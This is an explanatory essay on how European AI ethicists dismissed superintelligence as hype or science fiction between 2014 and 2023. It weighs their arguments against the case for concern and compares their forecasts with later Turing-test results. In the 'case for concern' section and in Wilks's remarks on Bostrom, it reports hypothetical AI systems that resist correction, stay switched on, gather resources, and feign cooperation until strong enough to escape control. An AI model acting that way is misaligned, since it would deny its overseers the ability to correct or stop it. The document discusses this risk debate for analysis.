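# European AI ethicists' dismissals of superintelligence as hype and science fiction, 2014 to 2023

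## Who dismissed superintelligence, and what were they dismissing?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Between 2014 and 2023, a growing number of scientists, and eventually the heads of the leading AI companies, warned that such a machine could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Over the same years, several of Europe's best-known writers on the ethics of AI and robots replied that the warning did not deserve serious attention. Between them, they called the machine implausible and accused the people who feared it of mistaking a tool for a person, distracting from damage AI was already doing, and giving the AI industry free advertising.

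### The machine and the explosion

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. He expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The British computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted that passage in a lecture, then argued that science fiction had helped to revive the idea in *Superintelligence*, the book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that made it famous.

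Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took the core of the idea from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control,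 a proviso Bostrom quotes in full.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition concerns only performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or wishing anyone ill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, performing about as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Bostrom thought progress would probably continue straight past this level, which he compared to a railway station where the train doesn't stop.

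In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which he pictured as being as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he made an exception for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He also defined intelligence in terms of behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can really understand anything. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or expect one of the exceptions to occur.

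"Singularity" is the most troublesome word in the debate. The novelist Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in 2005. It usually refers to the supposed point at which an intelligence explosion moves beyond human understanding and control. Its mathematical sense comes from a further idea about speed. If computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and machines running at the latest speed take over the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers pointed out that physics forbids this, though he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. Bostrom dropped the word, objecting to its "techno-utopian connotations", and did not base his argument on curves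 of accelerating progress. The several attacks on the singularity may therefore apply to Kurzweil's claims but not to Bostrom's.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's definition, in the paper *Existential Risk*, covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life". The public argument about AI has mostly been about extinction.

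### The case for concern

Two later papers set out the basic argument in plain form, one by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, and one by a largely Belgian group, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Put together, their versions run like this:

1. People can in principle build a machine far better than themselves at the kinds of thinking that bring power, such as planning, research and persuasion. Evolution made the human brain by crude local search, and Häggström thinks it would be bizarre if that search had hit on the best possible design.
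2. They may do so fairly soon, and a machine that can do AI research could shorten the last stretch through an intelligence explosion.
3. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what such a machine should do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, got what he asked for, and could no longer eat.
4. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, so a system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction.
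5. A superintelligent system could anticipate human attempts to stop it, and people would probably never regain control.

The failure in steps 3 and 4 is called misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish it from a second route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. That route does not require superintelligence, and refuting the five steps would not rule it out.

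Bostrom claimed that controlling superintelligence might be hard enough to need decades of preparation. He conceded that forecasts of human-level AI had been slipping by a year every year since the 1940s. As Brundage (2015) summarised his position in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and the outcomes ranged from extremely good to extinction. Brundage complained that newspaper rebuttals kept pointing to the limits of existing AI, which Bostrom had never denied.

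Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed expert opinion because some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or "considered [it] science fiction". In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to 549 people, most of them AI researchers or philosophers of AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040. Assuming that such machines would exist, respondents gave on average an 18% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which the questionnaire glossed as existential catastrophe. These figures deserve caution because only 170 people answered, and two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Enthusiasts for AGI put the probability of catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%, which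 is still high for something dismissed as science fiction.

### From 2014 to 2023

The argument reached the general public in two bursts.

- May 2014: Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in a newspaper that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".
- July and August 2014: Bostrom's book came out in Britain. Elon Musk recommended it and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
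- December 2014: Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter in which AI researchers, joined by Hawking and Musk, asked for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The letter does not mention extinction. Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which, Brundage reports, $1.5 million went towards a centre under Bostrom.
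- 22 March 2023: The same institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 33,000 signatures.
- End of May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

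The European critics mostly kept their views between 2015 and 2023, but some people changed theirs. Brundage quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggesting in early 2015 that AI might hit a wall of complexity well short of superintelligence. In 2023, Bengio was among the leading signatories of the pause letter.

### The critics

"European ethicist" here loosely means someone who held a post at a European university at the time and wrote or advised publicly on the ethics of AI or robots, whatever their nationality or training. The grouping matters because European governments and newspapers tended to consult these people. It excludes Americans such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, who made some of the same arguments.

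Only two of the six main figures are philosophers. Luciano Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, where Bostrom also worked, and his essays of 2015 and 2016 come closest to stating the dismissive case in full. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, became a professor in Vienna in 2015.

The others worked in robotics or computer science and had built systems themselves. Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory at the University of the West of England, published a newspaper article in August 2014, a few weeks after Bostrom's book appeared, under the headline "Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster". In its milder subheading, reproduced on the Guardian's index page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014), fears of ever cleverer machines are "misplaced", but "we need to be cautious". Joanna Bryson was a computer scientist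 at the University of Bath and later Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, according to *Principles of Robotics* (Bryson, 2020), a page on her own website. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris (now part of Sorbonne University), chaired the ethics committee of the French national research centre, the CNRS, and in 2017 published a book on the "myth" of the singularity. Virginia Dignum, also a computer scientist, taught at Delft University of Technology and moved to Umeå in northern Sweden in 2018.

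The six disagreed about a good deal, including what moral standing a robot could have, and some dismissed superintelligence more strongly than others. It would be unfair to treat them as a single movement.

### Roboethics and the ten-year horizon

Among other things, they shared a background in or close to roboethics, a field with established ways of treating the far future. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and the first symposium met in Sanremo in early 2004. That meeting still included speculation. *Outreach initiative*, a short history of the field from a robotics institute in Barcelona, lists "Robots beyond Humans" among the sessions.

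Two years later, Veruggio (2006) set a narrower scope in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, restricting it to developments foreseeable within a decade. The Roadmap came out of a workshop in Genoa funded by EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, and more than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to it. Veruggio called problems of robot consciousness, free will and emotion "premature" and aimed the ethics at the people who design, make and use robots.

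Veruggio did not deny that such machines might come. His companion paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, predicted that humanity would spend the 21st century alongside "the first alien intelligence" and counted surpassing human intelligence among the most ambitious aims of robotics. He expected learning robots to behave in ways their designers could not predict, and he wanted operators to be able to limit their autonomy. He added that none of this required "Sci-Fi scenarios". The paper also reports how the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted roboticists by their attitude to ethics. Her last group had "long-term" concerns, but the example given is the digital divide between rich and poor countries, not superintelligence.

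The German-based philosopher Rafael Capurro wrote in *The Quest for Roboethics* that questions about how people and robots interact now are "theoretically less ambitious but practically more important" than the possibility of moral machines. This was an early version of the later complaint that superintelligence is a distraction.

Britain produced the tradition's other founding document. In September 2010 two research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a robotics retreat where a group that included Bryson and Winfield drafted five rules for designers, sellers and users of robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted the text, which had been online since 2011. The rules treat robots as tools for which humans are responsible. The group wrote nothing about far-future machines, including whether they were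 possible.

They regretted that science fiction and the media dominated what the public knew about robots, and they thought fear-mongering had already happened. They worried about ending up like the scientists behind genetically modified crops, whom they thought nobody listened to any more. They promised to contact journalists who got things wrong. Winfield's 2014 article looks like an attempt to keep that promise, although this is an inference.

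None of this made roboethicists opponents of Bostrom's side. Boden and colleagues note with some pride that the 2015 paper *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the agenda behind that year's open letter, cited their principles. The tradition passed on a decision about scope. Veruggio set the far future aside for ten years, a period that had ended by 2016, but he did not show that the far future would never matter.

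### A divided continent

By the early 2020s, people who studied the dangers of AI had formed two loosely bounded communities. AI ethics focuses on present harms from AI, such as bias, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. AI safety focuses on the loss of control over very capable systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two despised each other like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström looked for hostility on both sides and found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He is not a neutral judge, since he places his own work mainly on the safety side, but he names his examples.

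Europeans were on both sides of the debate about superintelligence. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there, and the Guardian's index lists a feature on its founders less than three weeks after Winfield's article. Häggström, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wrote a book on the subject and debated AI takeover with Dignum in October 2023; he came away thinking that her side had no good argument. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz, feared above all that people would build machines able to suffer, and in 2021 he called for a moratorium on research that might lead to them. Vincent Müller is the hardest to place, because he doubted the case for concern but thought it deserved a proper refutation. He taught at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, held a post at Bostrom's institute and ran the expert survey with him,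 then published a paper with Michael Cannon against one of the case's main premises.

Proper refutations were scarce. Swoboda and colleagues observe that sceptics made their case mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, where different complaints easily run together. This section separates five of them. The first is that superintelligence will not come, or not within any future worth planning for, which contradicts the first two steps of the case for concern. The second is a fallback position that catastrophe is possible but too unlikely to deserve attention. The third is that the warnings anthropomorphise machines by attributing to them human traits, such as desires or malice, that they lack. This is an objection to steps 3 and 4, in which a machine acquires its own goals and defends them. The fourth is that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources away from present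 harms, and the fifth is that such talk is hype that advertises AI companies' products or helps them shape regulation. The last two complaints do not contradict any of the five steps, because even if warnings of extinction harmed regulation and raised share prices, the machine could still be as dangerous as Bostrom feared.

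## Why did they think superintelligence would not come?

Luciano Floridi made the fullest European case that superintelligence will not come, and he published it in four versions. The first, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. In January 2016 he condensed it for the Financial Times as *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. That May he expanded it for the online magazine Aeon as *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), and he later updated it in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). Whole paragraphs recur almost unchanged from one version to the next.

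In 2015, Floridi called the believers "Singularitarians" and ascribed three dogmas to them: that artificial superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. To him this looked like a religion, with a fight between Good and Evil and an approaching end, set far enough in the future that its prophets would not live to be proved wrong.

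By 2022 Floridi had loosened his wording of the first dogma to say that superintelligence was "likely or at least not impossible". That covers far more people, including Floridi himself, who says in the same article that such a machine is logically possible. His conclusion stayed the same, but his tone softened a little. In 2015 he called the belief "ludicrously implausible" and any worry about it "laughable", while in 2022 he called it only implausible and said nobody should lose sleep over it.

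### Possible but "utterly implausible"

Floridi agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, though he adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. His dismissal therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that, to the best of present knowledge, nobody will ever build one. In the 2022 version, he argues that if a Terminator were merely distant, "we should panic. Immediately", and he criticises experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time".

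Floridi distinguishes two senses of "could". A person who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow. A person could also be a butterfly dreaming of being human, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. Floridi thinks true AI, his term for AGI, is possible only in this second sense, like a calculation that would outlast the universe. He concludes that it will not happen. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer an argument like Chalmers's, whose premises are about what will happen unless something prevents it. Floridi still has to show that true AI is only logically possible.

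One of his reasons was that gradual progress could not turn existing technology into true AI, because adding zeros gives zero. He wrote in 2022 that today's and tomorrow's smart technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to get smarter by talking to people on Twitter. Within sixteen hours it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. He said Tay worked no better than a paper towel, soaking up whatever people spilled on it.

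Floridi also used an analogy that he credits to the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Climbing a tree is not the first step of a journey to the moon, because the journey ends at the top of the tree. In the Financial Times, Floridi used this to argue that existing smart technologies are no step towards full AI, however many tasks they take over. The analogy shows that a method can make steady progress and still have a ceiling, but not that the destination is out of reach, since people did get to the moon by rocket. To conclude that full AI will never come, Floridi also needs to show that present methods can't lead to it and that nobody will find a method that can. He asserts the first claim and offers little argument for the second.

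### Turkeys and flattening curves

He next criticized extrapolation, above all from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He borrowed a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, because at that rate a turkey's weight doubles about every 72 years. But real growth tends to follow an S-shaped curve, nearly exponential at first and then flat.

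The standard S-curve, which he reproduced, is the logistic:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k the early rate of growth and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − m)), so early data cannot rule out a ceiling, which supports Floridi. But early data also cannot show where the ceiling is, because doubling L and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k leaves the early part of the curve looking the same. A turkey's legs and heart obviously limit its growth. For Floridi's argument to work, the limit for machines would have to lie below human performance, and he gives no reason to think it does.

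In the same Financial Times article, Floridi makes a better objection, that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. His robot vacuum cleaner might clean ever faster and more cheaply, but it would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, made a similar point against Bostrom. He argued that faster processors had not by themselves made AI better. The improvement came from better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity, which let researchers carry out computations they had long only imagined. He gave deep learning's success in computer vision as an example. His point about capacity conflicts with Floridi's argument about zeros, because in vision, at least, more of the same hardware helped to produce something new.

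Wilks also went after the one equation in Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion:

dI/dt = O/R

Intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, O, divided by the difficulty of improving it, R. If the machine itself supplies the effort, O rises in proportion to I. Growth is then exponential if R stays constant, but only linear if R rises as fast as I. Wilks called this "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics", and he had a point, because until somebody measures R, the equation is equally consistent with explosive and slow growth.

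### Does anyone need to know how a mind works?

The one reason Floridi gives in every full version of the essay is human ignorance. He wrote in 2015 that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, not least because people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence.

Häggström replies that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, without any understanding, so engineers ought to be able to match the result. They can run evolutionary searches too, and they have the brain as a template. He explicitly assumes that nature is all there is and that intelligence is fundamentally information processing. He considers it extremely speculative to claim that only biological things can be intelligent.

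Floridi called this kind of reply "simply ridiculous", without mentioning Häggström, when Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024) interviewed him for *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*. He said that nature also made the solar system, and nobody thinks that people could therefore build one. He compared neuroscientists studying the brain to explorers who have only landed on the beach of an unknown continent.

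Floridi is right that "nature did it" doesn't entail "we can do it". But people can't build a solar system because it would take about two million trillion trillion kilograms of matter. A brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, and he names no comparable obstacle to building one. His own account of language models also weakens his argument. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial written a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Floridi (2023) said that these systems do statistically what people do by grasping meaning, a process that neuroscience has only begun to explore. Ignorance of the brain may prevent anyone from copying a mind, but engineers had already matched a good deal of human output in language without first finding out how people produce it.

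### The other church

Floridi has a second group of opponents, whom he calls "AItheists". They reason that AI is just computers, which only manipulate symbols according to rules and so cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no real AI and so no problem with it, and that everyone can relax and enjoy the gadgets. Floridi thinks they are overreacting to the Singularitarians. He also complains that the thing computers supposedly can't do keeps changing.

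Floridi's prime example of an AItheist was the American philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those he receives. His replies look fluent, but he understands nothing, and Searle argued that a computer running the same rules would understand nothing either. In 2014 Searle reviewed a book by Floridi together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, as Simeone (2022) notes, attacked both. He took Floridi for a believer in true AI. Floridi called that nonsense and said he agreed with much of Searle's position.

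Floridi is closer to the AItheists than his account of the two churches suggests. He and they say almost the same thing about machines but draw different conclusions. They infer that AI deserves little thought, whereas he thinks it is transforming work, politics and people's picture of themselves. The overlap shows in how he cites Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London. In 2022 Floridi cited a collection on the Chinese room that Bishop had co-edited when describing the AItheists' beliefs. In 2023 he cited Bishop in support of his own claim that language models have nothing to do with how brains handle meaning.

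In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop gives three arguments that a permanent "humanity gap" separates minds from computers.

- **Consciousness.** Over any limited stretch of time, he argues, one can map the successive states of a running program onto the successive states of any physical object, such as a rock or a cup of tea. If running the program were enough for conscious sensation, the tea would have it too. Bishop finds that absurd, so he rejects machine consciousness.
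- **Understanding.** Here he relies on Searle's room, and extends it to the neural networks that had recently learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos.
- **Insight.** Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, and so must be doing something no computer does.

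Bishop concludes from these arguments that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. Only Penrose's argument could support that, because it alone concerns what machines can do. The others concern sensations and understanding, and a machine without either might still outperform everyone at everything that matters for power. Penrose's argument also has a well-known flaw. To see that the unprovable statement is true, the mathematician must first know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system as complicated as a human mind or a large program. Bishop acknowledges the extensive criticism of Penrose's argument.

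He still thinks Hawking was right about an existential danger, though wrong about the singularity, and he locates that danger in autonomous weapons. As a comic example of how automated systems can escalate, he cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a book about flies was priced at $23,698,655.93. His serious example is the border between North and South Korea, where the South had installed armed sentry robots, with human operators, in 2010. If both sides had autonomous robots, he argues, the machines' lack of understanding could let a small incursion escalate into a nuclear confrontation before anyone intervened.

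### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's alternative to both churches, and his most original idea, is that AI has separated successful action from intelligence. For all of history, he says, anything that acted successfully needed some biological intelligence, if only that of a cat catching a mouse. In the interview with Vilaça and colleagues, he defined the new kind of agent as one that interacts with the world, learns from the interaction, and can change its own rules as a result. Unlike a river, which reshapes its valley without learning from doing so, an AI system learns from what it does, he argues, with no intelligence at all.

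Luciano Floridi argues that AI succeeds because people rebuild the world around it, which he calls "enveloping". Engineers design car factories so that every part arrives where the robot is programmed to pick it up. A dishwasher cleans dishes inside a box built for the purpose, and could not wash them at a sink. Driverless cars depend on satellites and painted lines, and could not navigate a rough track.

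He also uses the idea to predict roughly where AI will do best. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a debate about his 2023 book on AI ethics, includes his contrast between chess and football. The rules of chess generate every permitted move, so a program can play itself endlessly and learn from those games, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, whereas the rules of football only forbid certain things. He expects machines to get better at an activity the more people can make it like chess.

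Floridi took the same view of language models. In 2023 he wrote that they "do not think, reason or understand" and are not a step towards the AI of science fiction. Yet he judged ChatGPT's summary of the *Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student's. He also thought the popular label "stochastic parrots" was only partly fair, because these systems recombine what they have absorbed in new ways. He sees the danger as coming from people, or "humanity at large", who may misuse the machines or redesign whole cities for driverless cars and forget the people who live there.

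### Does the danger need understanding?

Much of this theory supports the people Floridi is arguing against, since neither Bostrom's definition nor Chalmers's requires understanding. Floridi predicts machines that perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human abilities. If those tasks included planning, scientific research and persuasion, the result would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if it understood nothing. He even grants these agents goals, at least loosely, since he told Vilaça and colleagues that they solve problems "in view of a goal" and learn from the outcome. A system that pursues a goal, learns and rewrites its own rules has most of the properties that the case for concern requires.

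The zero premise conceals this because "zero intelligence" can mean two things, and he moves between them. If it means no understanding, the premise may well be true, and adding zeros shows that machines will never understand, but not how well they will perform. If it means no ability to solve problems, the premise would bear on the danger, but it contradicts his own account of machines that solve ever more of them. In the 2024 interview he said that intelligence, in all its many forms, "means being human", and he compared the phrase "artificial intelligence" to "happily married bachelor". On that definition no machine could score above zero whatever it did, so the premise assumes its conclusion. In 2022 he had complained about the same move in the opposite direction, saying that if processing data ever more effectively counts as thinking by definition, "then we are having a linguistic debate".

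Floridi's use of evidence is similarly one-sided. In the Financial Times he reported that a judge asked a chatbot what was too small if a car would not fit in a parking space, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't a walking encyclopaedia. In 2023 ChatGPT had trouble naming Laura's mother's only daughter. Floridi took such failures to show a lack of understanding, though he conceded in passing in the editorial that most errors of this kind get fixed. But he did not count success as evidence of understanding, because a guest can't tell from clean dishes whether a person or a dishwasher washed them. This is consistent if good performance is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. However, it means that no achievement could count against his theory, so the theory gives no basis for predicting where achievement will stop.

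Floridi's work also contains a better argument, about performance. If the fire alarm goes off during a game of chess, the human player leaves the building, while the program plays on until it burns. If an agent needs understanding to cope with the unexpected, machines without it will work only in environments built around them, such as the inside of a dishwasher, and could not take over the world. Unlike his argument about the zeros, this claim can be tested, and Floridi attached some checkable predictions to it, including a bet on the Turing test.

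The envelope argument fits poorly with his own forecasts. In his reply to the Syndicate symposium, he expects the remaking of the world for AI to go further. If laboratories, markets, power grids and government offices all become places where software can read everything and act directly, the envelope will cover most of what anyone would need to control. Language models are also hard to fit into the argument, because they work with ordinary language, which people developed for talking to each other and never adapted for machines.

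### "Science fiction"

All four texts use superintelligence's resemblance to fiction to cast doubt on it. The longer ones list film robots from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards, and the FT article says that no "AI version of Godzilla" will enslave anyone. The idea does have ties to science fiction. Good was a consultant on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he ended his passage on the intelligence explosion by remarking that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

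Wilks said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "much more akin to science fiction", and was neither a study of AI technology nor an analysis of a concept. The book describes a machine that cooperates until it is strong enough to strike, which reminded him of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. He advised readers of any frightening article about AI to ask first whether the writer knows the technology, preferably from having built some. He thought Bostrom failed this test. Bostrom had suggested that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be at least weakly superintelligent if it could draw on the Library of Congress. Wilks answered that Watson was a set of shallow techniques from the 1990s that understood none of its texts and won largely because it could press the buzzer faster.

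That is a fair criticism of one example, but it became harder to defend as a general test of who deserves a hearing when Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* the same year. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, shares Bostrom's worry about control. Floridi deals with him in a footnote, which recommends David Leslie's 2019 review in *Nature*, *Raging robots, hapless humans*, as a guide to the limits of both Russell's and Bostrom's books. Floridi's article includes none of Leslie's reasoning, so readers have to look up the review to learn what is wrong with Russell's case. Wilks drew a narrower conclusion than Floridi. He thought superintelligence was highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagined, but he saw no reason to be sanguine about AI.

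Häggström replies that a forecast's likeness to science fiction is no evidence against it. The 1969 moon landing would have sounded like fiction to someone in 1920, as would smartphones and the internet to someone in 1980, and GPT-4 to someone in 2017. He suspects that speakers first used the label "science fiction" to appear sober at the start of their talks, and that repeating it convinced them the risk was silly.

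Floridi had an answer to part of this. A colleague once told him that people thought flying was impossible and then it happened, so true AI might happen too. Floridi pointed out that the same reasoning works for becoming immortal. He's right, and past surprises don't make any particular forecast likely. But Häggström uses past surprises only to show that sounding like fiction doesn't make a forecast unlikely, and a few examples are enough to show that.

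### Floridi since ChatGPT

Vilaça and colleagues asked Floridi whether generative AI had changed his view of the three dogmas. He said the problem had only got worse, because some people saw the technology do things they had thought impossible and concluded that the singularity was on its way. He complained that they offered no experiments, margin of error or timeline for their claims, and he also accused the companies of self-interest.

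Floridi's criticism had not softened by March 2025, when a conversation he had with Schismenos and Perperidis was first published in Greek. When they discussed whether Searle's critique still held, he said "Absolutely". He imagined a person and an AI on either side of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person sees sky, columns and faces, while the AI sees only blank white pieces and fits them together by shape, yet the finished picture looks the same. He also compared the singularity to astrology. He recommended joking about it, for instance about how AI struggles with simple tasks, because he thought ignoring it would be risky and debating it would dignify it.

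In the same year he published a longer defence of agency without intelligence and co-wrote *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025). The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get their meaning, and the title claims that language models get round it without solving it.

Early in 2026 four researchers, two of them philosophers, took the opposite side in *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that existing systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that their claim depends on functionalism, the theory that having a mind means functioning in the right way. Floridi would presumably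 agree with Salvaggio. But both sides accept that the systems do a great deal, and they disagree over whether to call it intelligence.

Floridi himself has proposed setting aside the question of whether AI systems really think. The abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, suggests asking instead what kind of agents they are and what their growing presence demands of people, which Bostrom could have accepted as a description of his own subject.

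## How did their forecasts turn out?

Floridi complained in 2022 that believers in superintelligence never stake anything on their predictions. He preferred Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who promised to eat his words if the internet didn't collapse in 1996. The following year, Metcalfe blended his article and drank it. Floridi also made a bet, and his essays contain several other testable claims. The table compares them with some forecasts from people who expected more of AI.

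| Who and when | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi, before 2018 | No program will win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, before 16 July 2018 | Right |
| Floridi, 2016 | His robot vacuum cleaner will never book itself a holiday with his credit card | Right, though other software now makes purchases |
| Floridi, 2016 | Existing smart technologies are not a step towards full AI | Looks wrong about performance, open about understanding |
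| Floridi, 2022 | No AI has passed the Turing test, and this will not change in the foreseeable future | First half right, second half wrong within three years |
| Floridi, 2022 | Machines will do more and more tasks, some of them beyond human abilities | Right |
| Floridi, 2022 | Ultraintelligence will never come | It has not come so far |
| Turing, 1950 | Machines will do well at his test by about 2000 | About 25 years too early |
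| Eric Schmidt of Google, 2013 | Many people in AI think a computer is close to passing the test within five years | About seven years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | True AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Wrong, on the usual meaning of the word |

### The Turing test

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Floridi called it a way to check whether AI is getting any closer. He considered passing necessary for a form of intelligence but not sufficient, just as a safe driver must be able to pass a driving test but passing doesn't prove that someone drives safely. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner gold medal by the date he took from Schmidt's remark. No program did. In 2022 he wrote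 that programs were still using tricks from the 1960s and failing the test, and that this was the state of AI "for any realistically foreseeable future".

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, soon began to test language models under controlled conditions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online test in which the most convincing version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a randomised experiment with five-minute conversations, in which GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and real people 67%. In both studies, each judge talked to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's original design.

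A year later, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a stricter version of the test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran it on two separate populations. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the people it competed against.

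GPT-4.5 met both Turing's standard for passing his test and a harder one that Floridi set in the Financial Times, while LLaMa-3.1 met only Turing's. Turing predicted that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, so a machine needs to fool at least 30% of judges. Floridi's standard was that judges should be unable to tell the difference 70% of the time.

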